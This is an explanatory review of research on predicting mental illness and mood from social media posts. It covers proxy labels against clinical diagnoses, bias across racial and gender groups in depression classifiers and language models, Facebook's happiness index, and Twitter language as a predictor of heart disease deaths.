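Researchers can check whether a model trained on such labels recognises people with an illness by testing it on patients. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues did this for schizophrenia in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019). The team included De Choudhury, who had led the 2013 depression study, and psychiatrists from Zucker Hillside Hospital in New York.

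They built three datasets from Twitter, each with a proxy label that earlier researchers had used:

- **Followers:** 861 users who followed the account of a support organisation for people with schizophrenia and their carers.
- **Self-reports:** 412 users who had tweeted that they had been diagnosed with schizophrenia.
- **Checked self-reports:** 153 users whose statements two psychiatrists judged to be genuine. The psychiatrists started with 635 users and read the statement itself along with the ten posts before it and the ten after.

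For each dataset, the researchers chose comparison users with similar numbers of posts, followers and accounts followed. They excluded anyone who had mentioned schizophrenia. This is a sensible way to keep patients out of the comparison group, but it also means nobody in that group talks about the illness.

The researchers recruited 88 patients aged 15 to 35, whom clinicians had diagnosed with schizophrenia or a related psychotic disorder in structured interviews, and 55 healthy volunteers. The participants shared their complete Facebook or Twitter archives. The researchers trained a fourth model on 80% of the archives and tested all four models on the rest, which came from 20 patients and nine healthy volunteers.

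All the models used the same kinds of feature: the 500 most frequent words and phrases in the training data, and 50 LIWC categories. (The counts in the last two columns follow from the published percentages.)

| Trained on | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on the test group | Patients flagged, of 20 | Healthy people flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-reports | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
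| Checked self-reports | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The model with the best cross-validation score was the worst at identifying patients. Labelling everyone a patient would have been correct for 20 of the 29 people. All three models trained on proxy labels classified fewer than 20 correctly, while the model trained on patients classified 22 correctly.

The scores are rough because so few people were tested. A model that guessed at random would score between about 0.27 and 0.73 in 19 tests out of 20, so neither the scores of the two self-report models nor the difference between them can be distinguished from chance. Ernala and colleagues concluded that having psychiatrists check the statements led to better predictions, but the model trained on the checked statements found more patients mainly because it flagged 23 of the 29 people, including eight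 of the nine who were healthy.

The result for followers is different, because an AUC as low as 0.20 is unlikely to come from guessing. Reversing the model's answers would have given an AUC of 0.80, close to that of the model trained on patients. So the model had learned a real difference between people but applied it the wrong way round. The words it most associated with schizophrenia included "mental health", "help", "illness", "thanks", "stigma" and "care", while "I'm" and swearwords made it less likely to predict schizophrenia. It therefore tended to classify patients who swore and wrote about themselves as healthy. The words it associated with schizophrenia look like the vocabulary of charities, clinicians and campaigners, who also follow such accounts.

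Ernala and colleagues examined some of the errors. The followers model flagged one healthy volunteer who had joked about using a phone "in day mode because I am mentally ill". The checked model missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies. It had learned to rely on words such as "alone", "cry" and "die", but the patients did not post about their symptoms or ask for support the way people who announced a diagnosis did.

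### Tweets against Facebook posts

The three proxy models might have failed this test even if their labels had been perfect, because they learned from tweets, while 99% of the posts by patients and healthy volunteers came from Facebook. People write differently on the two platforms, and many of the patients had private accounts. The patients also averaged more than 100,000 posts each, compared with fewer than 5,000 in any of the proxy groups.

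Ernala and colleagues anticipated that language might differ between Twitter and Facebook. To compare the two, they represented the words from each platform as lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. On a scale where 1 is identical, the similarity between tweets and Facebook posts was 0.98 for the patients and 0.84 for the healthy volunteers. They concluded that the language on the two platforms was equivalent.

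Their other results make this hard to accept. On a similar measure, the self-reports scored 0.98 for similarity to the patients and the followers scored 0.91. Yet the self-report model did no better than chance on the patients, so a similarity of 0.98 evidently does not mean that a model trained on one group will work on the other. The healthy volunteers' writing also differed more between the two platforms (a similarity of 0.84) than the followers' writing differed from the patients'.

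The model trained on patients also had an advantage unrelated to label quality, because the same team had recruited its training and test groups in the same way, and both groups used the same platforms. It may even have benefited from differences between the platforms, since 83% of the patients gave the researchers Facebook data, compared with 58% of the healthy volunteers. A model that only detected whether posts came from Facebook would therefore have done somewhat better than chance.

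The three models did not work on these patients, but the test doesn't show how much of the failure came from the labels and how much from the change of platform. Researchers could separate the two by training a model on self-reports from Facebook, or by collecting tweets from more patients than the 15 who provided them here. The change of platform alone is a less convincing explanation for the model trained on followers, because it would be more likely to reduce a score to 0.5 than to 0.2.

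Another objection is that the result may not apply to depression, because the illness studied was schizophrenia, which is much rarer and affects language differently. Still, the evidence on depression supports the same conclusion. Of the people whom Kelley and colleagues labelled as depressed because of words they had posted, only half had scored above the questionnaire's threshold.

### Moving between datasets

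In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) tested depression classifiers on platforms other than the one each was trained on and found that accuracy fell substantially. They also found several confounding factors, differences unrelated to depression between the groups being compared, that could lead others to overestimate how well such classifiers work.

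In this test, unlike Ernala and colleagues', both the training and test labels were proxies. A loss of accuracy could mean that people express depression differently on each platform, or that the labels on each platform pick out different people. The loss is a reason to be wary of using a classifier on a new platform, but it can't show which set of labels more accurately identifies people with depression.

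Datasets from a single platform can differ almost as much. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) compares three from Reddit. The depressed group in RSDD consists of users who had stated a diagnosis, and the dataset excludes their posts in mental health forums. The dataset for the 2018 edition of eRisk, a series of shared tasks on detecting risks early from people's posts, is also based on stated diagnoses but includes those posts. In the third dataset, TRT, the depressed group consists of people who had started a discussion in a support forum.

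A model trained on the eRisk data can do well by recognising conversations in support forums, but it will lose that advantage on RSDD. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe in *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* that accuracy tends to fall significantly when a model is trained on one such dataset and tested on another, even with methods designed to adapt it to new data.

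### Newer models, similar labels

Researchers have since applied much better language models to data of this kind. In *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, Hasan and Saquer (2026) bring together four datasets. Three are for detecting suicidal thoughts, mental disorders in general and bipolar disorder, and the fourth is for telling several disorders apart. They report that transformers and other neural networks reach F1 scores of about 93% to 99% on these datasets. F1 combines precision and recall into a single score that is high only when both are high.

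These scores show only that a model can reproduce the labels, although Hasan and Saquer take them as further evidence that the datasets are useful. In Ernala and colleagues' study, the followers model had the highest F1 in cross-validation, 0.91, but then identified only two of the 20 patients in a test group of 29 people. F1 also depends on the base rate. Flagging everyone in that group would have given an F1 of 0.82, slightly better than the 0.80 of the model trained on patients.

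A score can be too high to reflect accurate detection of depression. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 people who have truthfully stated a diagnosis of depression and 1,000 random users, of whom 70 are depressed but have never mentioned it. A model that recognised depression perfectly would flag 1,070 people, but 70 of these would count as errors because they are labelled healthy, so its F1 would be about 97%. To reach 99%, a model would have to miss at least 50 of those 70 people, which it could do only by detecting disclosure instead of depression. Whether this applies to a dataset depends on how its makers chose the comparison group.

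Owen and colleagues also list a 2024 study that prompted a language model to screen Twitter users for depression, with 1,684 people who had reported a diagnosis and 11,788 who had not. Unlike a model trained on one dataset, a prompted model doesn't learn that dataset's peculiarities, such as its pop fans, because it works from instructions and information about depression from its earlier training. But testing it on such data still measures how well it finds people who have announced a diagnosis.

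Some newer tasks use better labels. For eRisk in 2021, 80 Reddit users completed the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire on the severity of depression, and teams had to estimate each user's answers from that user's posts. The results can therefore count as evidence about symptoms, including those of people who had never announced a diagnosis, but 80 people are too few for a precise estimate of accuracy.

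## Facebook posts matched to medical records, and whom the models miss

A diagnosis in a medical record doesn't depend on what the patient has posted, so it avoids the main problem with public statements of diagnosis. Few researchers have had access to such records. Of the 16 Twitter datasets with ground truth in Di Cara's review, 12 relied on questionnaires or users' own reports and the other four on deaths by suicide. For *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018), Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues obtained the medical records and Facebook posts of the same patients and tested whether posts written before a diagnosis could predict it.

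### Patients in an emergency department

Over 26 months, the researchers approached 11,224 patients in the emergency department of a large urban teaching hospital. About a quarter agreed to share their social media data and medical records, and 1,175 were able to log in to Facebook and let the researchers download up to six years of posts. Of these, 176 had a diagnosis code for depression. Of the 176, 114 had written at least 500 words on Facebook before the code first appeared in their records, and 49 had written nothing.

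For each of the 114 depressed patients, the researchers randomly chose five patients without a depression code and used only what they had posted before the same date. Using the same date avoids a problem in the 2013 Twitter study, where the two groups' posts came from different periods. Choosing five also meant that one patient in six was depressed, close to the 15% among everyone who had shared their posts. The 683 patients in the final sample were 30 years old on average; 77% were women and 70% were Black.

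The classifier used 5,381 common words and two-word phrases, along with 200 topics that a topic model had found in the posts. In cross-validation, the researchers kept each depressed patient in the same part of the data as the five comparison patients, and no patient was in both the training and test data. They also tested other kinds of information:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Times of day and days of the week | 0.54 |
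| Demographics | 0.57 |
| Length and frequency of posts | 0.59 |
| Words, phrases and topics | 0.69 |

Adding the other information to the text did not improve the result. The researchers report an F1 of 0.66 with groups of equal size, which they consider comparable to the results of the questionnaire studies on Twitter. But flagging every patient in such a sample would give an F1 of 0.67, so the AUC is better evidence that the classifier had learned something.

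Eichstaedt and colleagues tested how early the posts became informative by using six-month windows of text from 307 patients, 56 of them depressed. Posts from the last six months before diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72. Posts from three to nine months before diagnosis gave 0.62, which was still better than chance. With only 56 depressed patients, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, but we would expect the AUC to rise towards the date of diagnosis if the posts reflected a developing illness.

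The researchers describe this as predicting depression up to three months in advance. The three months end at the first medical record of depression, so people probably wrote some of these posts while already depressed, as in Reece and colleagues' study.

Patients who were later diagnosed with depression used more first-person singular pronouns and more words for sadness and negative emotion. The topic most strongly associated with a later diagnosis was medical care, with words such as "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". Eichstaedt and colleagues note that depressed people visit emergency departments more often. But doctors also have more chances to record a diagnosis for patients they see more often, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise frequent patients. The researchers matched patients by date but not by number of visits, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

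*Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* linked the posts and records of 999 patients, and it also suggests that such classifiers detect more than mood. Facebook language improved on demographic predictions for 18 of 21 categories of illness, and its predictions were particularly good for diabetes as well as for depression, anxiety and psychosis.

### What a recorded diagnosis leaves out

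A depression code in a medical record does not always mean a doctor has diagnosed depression. Eichstaedt and colleagues acknowledge that it may only record what a patient said about a past illness, and that it does not prove the patient had symptoms or treatment at the time. They cite research that found such codes moderately accurate.

The records also omit depressed people whom no doctor has diagnosed. In the meta-analysis that Reece and colleagues used, general practitioners recognised about half of their depressed patients. Suppose the records in this study also missed half and contained no false diagnoses. Then 176 of the 999 patients without a code would have been depressed, including about 100 of the 569 in the comparison group. If those 100 wrote like the diagnosed patients, the classifier could not have told the two groups apart. Its AUC for separating depressed patients from healthy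 ones would then be about 0.73, not the measured 0.69, because 0.824 × 0.73 + 0.176 × 0.5 = 0.69. Missing diagnoses can therefore make a classifier look less accurate than it is, or more accurate if it has learned who gets diagnosed instead of who is ill.

The researchers excluded 36 patients from the comparison group because they were taking antidepressants but had no diagnosis code for depression, and another 40 because they had related diagnoses such as recurrent depression, bipolar disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder. These exclusions make the labels more reliable, but they probably also make the task easier than it would be in a clinic, where a classifier would have to deal with such patients.

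Incomplete records also affect the paper's claim that the classifier was about as accurate as screening questionnaires. Eichstaedt and colleagues based this comparison on an earlier study of 1,551 elderly Americans, much older than the Facebook users, which compared questionnaire results with diagnoses in Medicare insurance claims. That study treated the questionnaires as the standard and tested the insurance claims against them. Eichstaedt and colleagues reversed this and counted every disagreement as the questionnaire's error.

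A good questionnaire can look imprecise when medical records miss some depressed patients. If 200 of 1,000 patients are depressed and doctors have recorded 100 of them, a perfect questionnaire would flag all 200, but its precision against the records would be only 50%. So although the classifier agreed with medical records about as well as questionnaires did in another population, it may still have been worse than questionnaires at finding depressed people.

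Unequal access to care may also lead doctors to miss depression more often in some groups than in others. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) cites evidence that Black and Hispanic Americans are less likely than White Americans to receive treatment for depression. A classifier trained on medical records could learn to miss the same people doctors miss, and testing it on other records would not reveal the problem.

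### Gender and race in the Twitter datasets

Aguirre and colleagues tested whether depression classifiers work equally well for different groups. They used the 2015 shared task dataset and a larger dataset of 2,800 Twitter users that included some of the same people. In both, half of the users had publicly stated a diagnosis of depression. The datasets did not record race, so the researchers used a program to infer race and gender from the words in people's tweets and kept only users for whom its confidence was above 95%.

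White people and women were overrepresented in both datasets compared with what the researchers expected from surveys of Twitter use and depression. Hispanic people were the most underrepresented group, and the training data for the shared task contained no Hispanic men. There were so few Asian, Black and Hispanic users that the researchers had to combine them into one category, people of colour.

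On the shared task data, the classifier had an F1 of 0.77 for White women, 0.76 for men of colour and only 0.41 for women of colour. On the larger dataset, it did best for women of colour and worst for men of colour:

| Group | F1, all training data | F1, equal numbers from each group |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.48 |

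Aguirre and colleagues conclude that the classifiers were generally worse for people of colour. The reversal between datasets suggests, less specifically, that accuracy was unpredictable for groups with few members. Some of the differences may also come from the groups' different base rates, which affect F1.

Training the classifier on equal numbers of people from each group narrowed the gap, but mostly by making it worse for everyone except men of colour. Their score rose by only three points, while the other groups' scores fell by between nine and 15. On the shared task data, error rates were still higher for people of colour than for White users when each group had the same amount of training data, so a shortage of data from people of colour was probably not the only cause.

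The researchers also checked whether first-person pronouns were a sign of depression in every group. On the shared task data, people of colour who had announced a diagnosis used them no more often than those who had not. On the larger dataset, this was true only of men of colour.

### Black and White Facebook users

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, with users who had reported their own race. They recruited people through the survey company Qualtrics, gave them the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and collected their Facebook posts. Of the 2,121 people who had written at least 300 words, 438 were Black. The researchers matched Black and White participants by age and gender, which left 434 in each group.

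In the sample as a whole, people with higher depression scores used "I", "me" and "my" more often, as in earlier research, but this pattern held only among White participants. Overall, Black participants used these words more often than White participants did, and their use did not vary with their depression scores.

Rai and colleagues also examined 23 topics that expressed negative emotions and were associated with depression in the whole sample. Five of these, including self-criticism, worthlessness and feeling like an outsider, were associated with depression in White participants but not in Black participants. For the other 18, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The association may have held for both groups, or the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

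The researchers then trained one model on each group to predict depression scores from words, phrases, LIWC categories and topics. The table shows how closely the predictions correlated with the scores of people who were not in the training data:

| Trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

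The models explain at most about 15% of the variation in scores, and less than 2% for Black participants. With 434 people in each group, the gap between 0.39 and 0.13 would almost never arise by chance, but the gap between 0.20 and 0.13 in the second row easily could.

Some of the 0.39 may come from age and gender cues in the text. In *Head versus heart*, another study of Facebook users, age and gender alone predicted depression scores with a correlation of 0.25, and the best language model raised this only to 0.31. Matching gave the Black and White groups similar ages and genders, but a model could still use age and gender to predict depression within each group.

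De Choudhury said in Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts* that researchers had not previously understood how demographic factors affect this kind of measurement.

### Explanations for the gap

The model trained on Black participants did no better than the one trained on White participants. If Black participants had simply expressed depression in different words, the first model should have learned those words and done well. Its training group was small for a model with thousands of features, but a White group of the same size was enough to reach 0.39. Black participants' ways of expressing depression may still have varied more from person to person, in which case a model would need more examples to learn them.

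Rai and colleagues suggest that the difference in pronouns may reflect different ideas of the self, because some psychologists argue that White Americans tend to see themselves as more independent of other people. They did not test this.

Black participants may also differ in what they are willing to tell friends and relatives on Facebook. They wrote only a little less than White participants, with a median of about 12,600 words compared with 14,300, so the amount of text cannot explain the gap. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that Facebook posts are highly public, and that Black users may have extra reasons to keep mental illness private because they face discrimination. Rai and colleagues had suggested that depression "may not manifest in language for Black individuals", which De Freitas considers too broad a conclusion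 to draw from public posts.

A difference in what the questionnaire measures is a less likely explanation. Rai and colleagues cite two studies which found that equally depressed people tend to give the same answers on the PHQ-9 across racial groups. Noisier scores could lower the correlation, but to reduce it from 0.39 to 0.13, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in depression would have to be only about a tenth as large for Black participants as for White participants.

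The choice of measure can affect comparisons between racial groups. Aguirre and colleagues describe two national surveys that disagreed. One used the PHQ-9 and found no significant racial differences in rates of depression. The other used the DSM-5 criteria and found depression 1.25 times as common among White Americans as among minorities.

Eichstaedt and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the finding about pronouns. Their sample was 70% Black, yet first-person singular pronouns were among the best predictors of a diagnosis, with a standardised coefficient of 0.19 after controlling for demographics. If the association existed only among the other 30%, their coefficient would have to be roughly 0.6 to produce that average. The paper cites a meta-analysis that found a typical correlation of only 0.13, so the association probably held for at least some of the Black patients.

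The two studies differ in several ways that might explain this. One used recorded diagnoses and the other used questionnaire scores, and the hospital patients were about eight years younger on average. The most useful comparison would be between the classifier's accuracy for Black patients and its accuracy for White patients, but Eichstaedt and colleagues did not report these separately.

### Other languages

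Researchers had long thought that the link between using the word "I" and depression was weak but widespread. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection* cites a suggestion that the link is equally strong across ages and genders, and in public and private writing. *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, a review of earlier reviews, still lists the use of "I" as the most consistent sign of depression in language.

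Studies in East Asian languages have often failed to find a link between depression and first-person singular pronouns. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* describes a model in which these pronouns were not important. The researchers explain that depressed users of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, often omit the subject of a sentence, and that Chinese speakers sometimes say "I" to show empathy with the listener. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant association in Korean, whose speakers also often omit pronouns. All the Korean patients had bipolar disorder, which may also have weakened the association.

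Omitted pronouns cannot explain the American result, since the Black participants used "I" more often than the White participants. The Korean study also found that other words still indicated depression, including those about death, health and negative emotions. A model for a new language can use such words, but retraining on Black Americans' posts did not solve the problem.

### Whether language models narrow the gaps

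De Freitas also argued that newer language models might work better on Black users' posts. Rai and colleagues tried BERT, an early transformer trained on books and Wikipedia, while later models were trained on far more varied text. But BERT's limitations cannot fully explain the gap, because the main results came from simpler methods that worked well for White participants.

Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, compared an older and a newer model on transcripts of clinical interviews. Interviews are also closer to the private settings in which De Freitas expected people to reveal more. The researchers trained Mental-RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on the interviews, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini one labelled example before asking it about each of the others. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity,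 where 0.5 is guessing:

| Group | Depressed participants | Mental-RoBERTa | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 23 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Men | 19 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| African American | 9 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Hispanic | 3 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| White | 21 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

GPT-4o-mini was most accurate for African American participants and least accurate for White participants, the opposite of what Rai and colleagues had found on Facebook. This fits De Freitas's argument that the setting matters, but it is weak evidence because only nine of the African American participants were depressed. Detecting one more or one fewer of them would change the group's balanced accuracy by more than five percentage points.

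Junias and colleagues report that the newer model reduced the gender gap, but whether it did depends on the measure. The difference in recall between women and men fell from 14 points to seven, while the difference in balanced accuracy grew from six points to ten. Both models did worse on men, as did the emotion classifiers that Smirnov and colleagues tested. Telling GPT-4o-mini to treat everyone equally reduced the gender gap in recall to three points but did not consistently reduce the racial gaps.

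The researchers also tried to make Mental-RoBERTa fairer by penalising differences between groups during training. Recall became almost identical for the three racial groups, between 98% and 100%, because the model now flagged nearly everyone. Only 12% of the Hispanic participants it flagged were depressed. Training the model to improve on whichever group it performed worst on gave a better compromise. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.78 for Hispanic participants but fell from 0.75 to 0.65 for White participants.

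Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, tested seven models on short speech recordings in English, Spanish and Dutch. Accuracy varied more with age than with gender, and was generally highest in English. Each test used only about 31 recordings, so many of the differences between models could be due to chance. The researchers could not examine ethnicity, because balancing the groups for it as well would have left too little data.

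Language models' assessments can also change when the prompt states a person's race. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) added a race or gender to summaries of hospital stays and asked a small open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, whether the patient was at risk of depression. On average, the model rated Black patients at higher risk than White patients, and women at higher risk than men, by about 4%. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) asked four language models to simulate people of different races, gender identities, incomes and relationship statuses. The 28,800 responses did not match the rates of mental illness in any real population, and the demographic details affected them far more than the choice of model did.

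Equal accuracy in diagnosis would not guarantee equal treatment either. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) describes a study in which Bouguettaya and colleagues gave four language models psychiatric case descriptions with and without the patient's race. The diagnoses mostly stayed the same, but the models often recommended different treatment when the patient was described as African American.

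## Facebook's happiness index and emotion words as a measure of mood

Most of the researchers described so far assumed that people who feel bad use more negative words. Others tested this by asking people how they felt and comparing the answers with their posts. One early test was of an index that Facebook had built.

### Gross National Happiness

In 2009 Facebook began publishing a daily graph of the mood of the United States. Adam Kramer, an intern on its data team, explained that the company counted the positive and negative words in users' status updates. The index rose on Mother's Day and Father's Day and fell a few days after each, for no known reason.

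Kramer (2010), in *An Unobtrusive Behavioral Model of "Gross National Happiness"*, defined the index as a standardised difference between the two kinds of words:

**index = (*p* − average *p*) / SD of *p* − (*n* − average *n*) / SD of *n***

Here *p* and *n* are the day's shares of positive and negative words, and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much each share varies from day to day. Suppose positive words average 5% with an SD of 0.2, and negative words average 2% with an SD of 0.1. A day with 5.4% positive and 1.9% negative words would score 2 + 1 = 3, and an average day would score 0. Dividing by the SD keeps whichever share varies more from dominating the index.

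People write "Happy Mother's Day" whatever their mood, and "happy" counts as a positive word, so the index can peak on holidays without any change in mood. In the example, if updates averaged ten words, about four extra greetings in every 100 updates would raise the positive share from 5% to 5.4%.

Kramer also found that, among individual users, happier people wrote more positive words and fewer negative ones. The World Database of Happiness, a research archive, nevertheless excludes Kramer's paper from its collection of findings, with the note "no valid measure of happiness used".

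*Can Well-Being be Measured Using Facebook Status Updates?* (Wang, Kosinski and colleagues, 2014) compared the index with a questionnaire, the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Over a year, an average of 34 Facebook users filled it in each day, and the researchers averaged the scores by day, week, month, quarter and half-year. The scores did not correlate significantly with the index, and the coefficient was negative. Life satisfaction tended to be higher when status updates contained more negative words. Wang and colleagues concluded that the index was not a valid measure of mood or well-being.

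The conclusion about mood is stronger than the evidence supports. People answering the questionnaire judge their lives as a whole, and a pleasant Sunday might improve their mood without changing that judgement. The daily averages were also imprecise. Scores run from 5 to 35, and if individuals typically differ from the average by seven points, the mean of 34 people will typically be off by 1.2 points. That is probably more than a nation's life satisfaction changes from one day to the next. Monthly averages are more precise because each includes about 1,000 people, but there are only 12 of them to correlate.

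Kramer's result and this one can both be right. Happier people may use more positive words than unhappy people do, while the country's daily total rises and falls with greetings, football results and news.

### Comparing posts with how people felt

Even between individuals, the link is weak and inconsistent. Liu, Tov and colleagues (2015) found in *Do Facebook Status Updates Reflect Subjective Well-Being?* that users' positive expressions did not correlate with their life satisfaction, and that negative expressions did only if they came from the previous nine or ten months.

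Life satisfaction is different from emotion, so it is fairer to test emotion words against what people report about their emotions. In 2015, researchers compared the emotion words of 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users with their answers to the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, an established questionnaire on how people generally feel. The correlations were statistically significant but mostly between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, emotion words account for 4% of the variation in questionnaire scores, and in a random pair of users, the one who used more negative words would be the one with more negative feelings about 56% of the time. Using only posts from around the survey date rarely helped, and neither did selecting people who said they often expressed emotions online.

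In *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) tested whether Facebook posts reveal a person's mood at the moment, which may be easier to see in posts than general tendencies. In four experience-sampling studies, young adults reported how they felt throughout the day. Their reported feelings did not predict the emotion words in their posts, or vice versa.

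Four small studies might have missed a weak relation, so the researchers simulated much larger ones. With enough observations the relation became significant, but in three of the six models it ran in the wrong direction. A larger sample would have made the wrong answer in those three models look well established, although researchers often defend word counts by saying that errors disappear in large samples.

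Kross and colleagues also asked judges to read the posts and rate how emotional they were. In every analysis, these ratings predicted how the writers felt. The posts therefore contained information about feelings that the word counts missed. For example, the invented post "Third time this week they've cancelled on me" contains no emotion word, but most readers would guess that the writer is upset.

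Emotion words are a poor guide to mood in private conversation too, so the problem isn't limited to social media, where people choose what to show their friends. For *The Language of Well-Being*, 185 people wore audio recorders and reported their emotions four times a day. Warren (2019) reports in *People who use more happy words are not necessarily happier* that the participants' use of emotion words was not associated with their mood across 1,579 measurements of their speech.

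Trained models do somewhat better than lists of emotion words. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2017), in *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users*, predicted life satisfaction from Facebook updates with a correlation of 0.36. This accounts for about 13% of the variation, which is too little to judge an individual by.

Current language models ought to do better still because they use whole sentences, as the judges did, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Language models still made more errors on men's posts in Smirnov and colleagues' test on TalkLife, while Tieleman and colleagues' model estimated depression scores well from conversations with a mental health chatbot.

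Both tests were easier than the one that dictionaries failed in 2019. TalkLife users choose a mood to display with the post, so people who hide their sadness in the text can also hide it in the label. Users of a mental health chatbot have come to talk about how they feel. On an ordinary Facebook page, a better reader can detect a feeling that the writer implies, but not one that the writer leaves out of the post.

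### A depression index for American states

Some researchers hoped to avoid this problem by measuring depression in whole populations instead of individuals. In *Social Media as a Measurement Tool of Depression in Populations*, De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz (2013) built an index of depression from tweets and compared it with official survey rates for American states.

They recruited users with the same kind of Mechanical Turk survey as in the other 2013 study, but chose more extreme groups: 117 people who scored 30 or more on the CES-D, and 157 who scored 10 or less. They then trained a classifier to label individual tweets. Every tweet that a depressed user had posted in the three months after the reported onset counted as "depression-indicative", whatever its content, and every tweet by the other group counted as "standard". One of the paper's examples of a depression-indicative tweet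 begins "Having a job again makes me happy".

The best classifier was right about 75% of the time, while labelling every tweet "standard" would have been right 65% of the time. The researchers split the tweets at random for cross-validation, so the same people's tweets would have been in both the training and test data, as in Reece and colleagues' study. The classifier also used each user's follower count and posting habits, which make individuals easy to recognise. It was probably less accurate on tweets from people outside the training data, the only kind it would be used on when measuring a state.

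The index used almost the same formula as Kramer's, with the numbers of depression-indicative and standard tweets in place of positive and negative words. De Choudhury and colleagues calculated it from about 132 million tweets posted in the second half of 2010 and compared it with depression rates from a 2008 telephone survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The correlation across states was 0.51.

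That is a moderate match, and the estimate is imprecise. The paper gives the number of states as 50 in one place and 40 in another, and with either number the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.7. The comparison also did not test the main advantage the researchers claimed for the index, that it could follow depression between surveys. Differences between states may last for years, because they reflect income, age and climate. An index could reproduce those differences perfectly and still miss a rise in depression from one month to the next.

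The researchers also ranked 20 cities and found a closer match (an R² of 0.64, or a correlation of 0.8). All 20 came from a list of the country's unhappiest cities, so the result does not show that the index could distinguish happy cities from unhappy ones. The direction of the match is also unclear. The researchers report that the index rose with a city's rank and that lower ranks were worse. If rank 1 was the unhappiest city, the index should have fallen, unless they reversed the ranks in their chart.

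Other patterns seemed to agree with clinical research. The index was higher for women than for men, higher in winter than in summer, and highest at around midnight. The midnight peak is partly circular, because the classifier used whether a tweet was posted at night as a feature. If it had learned that depressed users tweet late, it would rate any late tweet as more likely to be depression-indicative, even one from a cheerful person.

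### Angry tweets and heart disease

The best-known study of places, *Psychological Language on Twitter Predicts County-Level Heart Disease Mortality* (Eichstaedt, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015), compared the language of tweets from 1,347 counties, home to 88% of Americans, with the counties' death rates from atherosclerotic heart disease, in which fatty deposits narrow the arteries. The researchers collected 826 million tweets from June 2009 to March 2010 and could assign 148 million of them to a county from the location in the user's profile.

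They used the tweets in two ways. First, they counted words from eight dictionaries and correlated each count with the death rate. Counties whose tweets had more words for anger, hostile relationships and boredom had higher death rates, and counties whose tweets had more words for positive emotion had lower ones. The correlations were small, at most 0.17 in either direction.

Secondly, they trained a model on all the words, phrases and topics at once and tested it on counties kept out of the training data. Its predictions correlated at 0.42 with the actual death rates. A model with ten conventional predictors, including income, smoking, diabetes and obesity, reached 0.36. Adding those ten predictors to the tweet-based model did not improve its predictions.

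The advantage over the conventional model was only just significant (*p* = 0.049), so a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in 20. Brown and Coyne later pointed out that the conventional model's county figures for smoking, diabetes, obesity and high blood pressure were statistical estimates, and errors in them would have made the model less accurate.

It isn't obvious why tweets would predict deaths from heart disease, because the median Twitter user was 31 and people who die of heart disease are mostly much older. Eichstaedt and colleagues wrote that "the people tweeting are not the people dying" and suggested that young people's tweets reveal stresses that older residents of their community share.

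### Brown and Coyne's reanalysis

Brown and Coyne (2018), in *Does Twitter language reliably predict heart disease?*, reproduced the published figures from the original data and then tested the same dictionaries on suicide. Heart disease develops over decades, during which many people move to another county. Suicide depends much more on a person's recent state of mind, so Brown and Coyne argued that if tweets reflect a community's psychological health, they should track suicide at least as well as heart disease. They had suicide figures for 741 of the counties.

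| Words expressing | Correlation with heart disease deaths | Correlation with suicides |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Negative relationships | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| Negative emotions | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Disengagement | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Positive emotions | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Engagement | −0.16 | −0.03 |

Counties with angrier tweets had fewer suicides. Suicide rates were higher where people tweeted about hiking, friends and family, and lower where they tweeted about hangovers and reality television.

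Brown and Coyne then divided the counties into a northern and a southern half, along a line through Missouri and Kansas. These correlations with heart disease take account of income and education:

| Words expressing | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Disengagement | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| Positive emotions | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Engagement | −0.19 | 0.04 |

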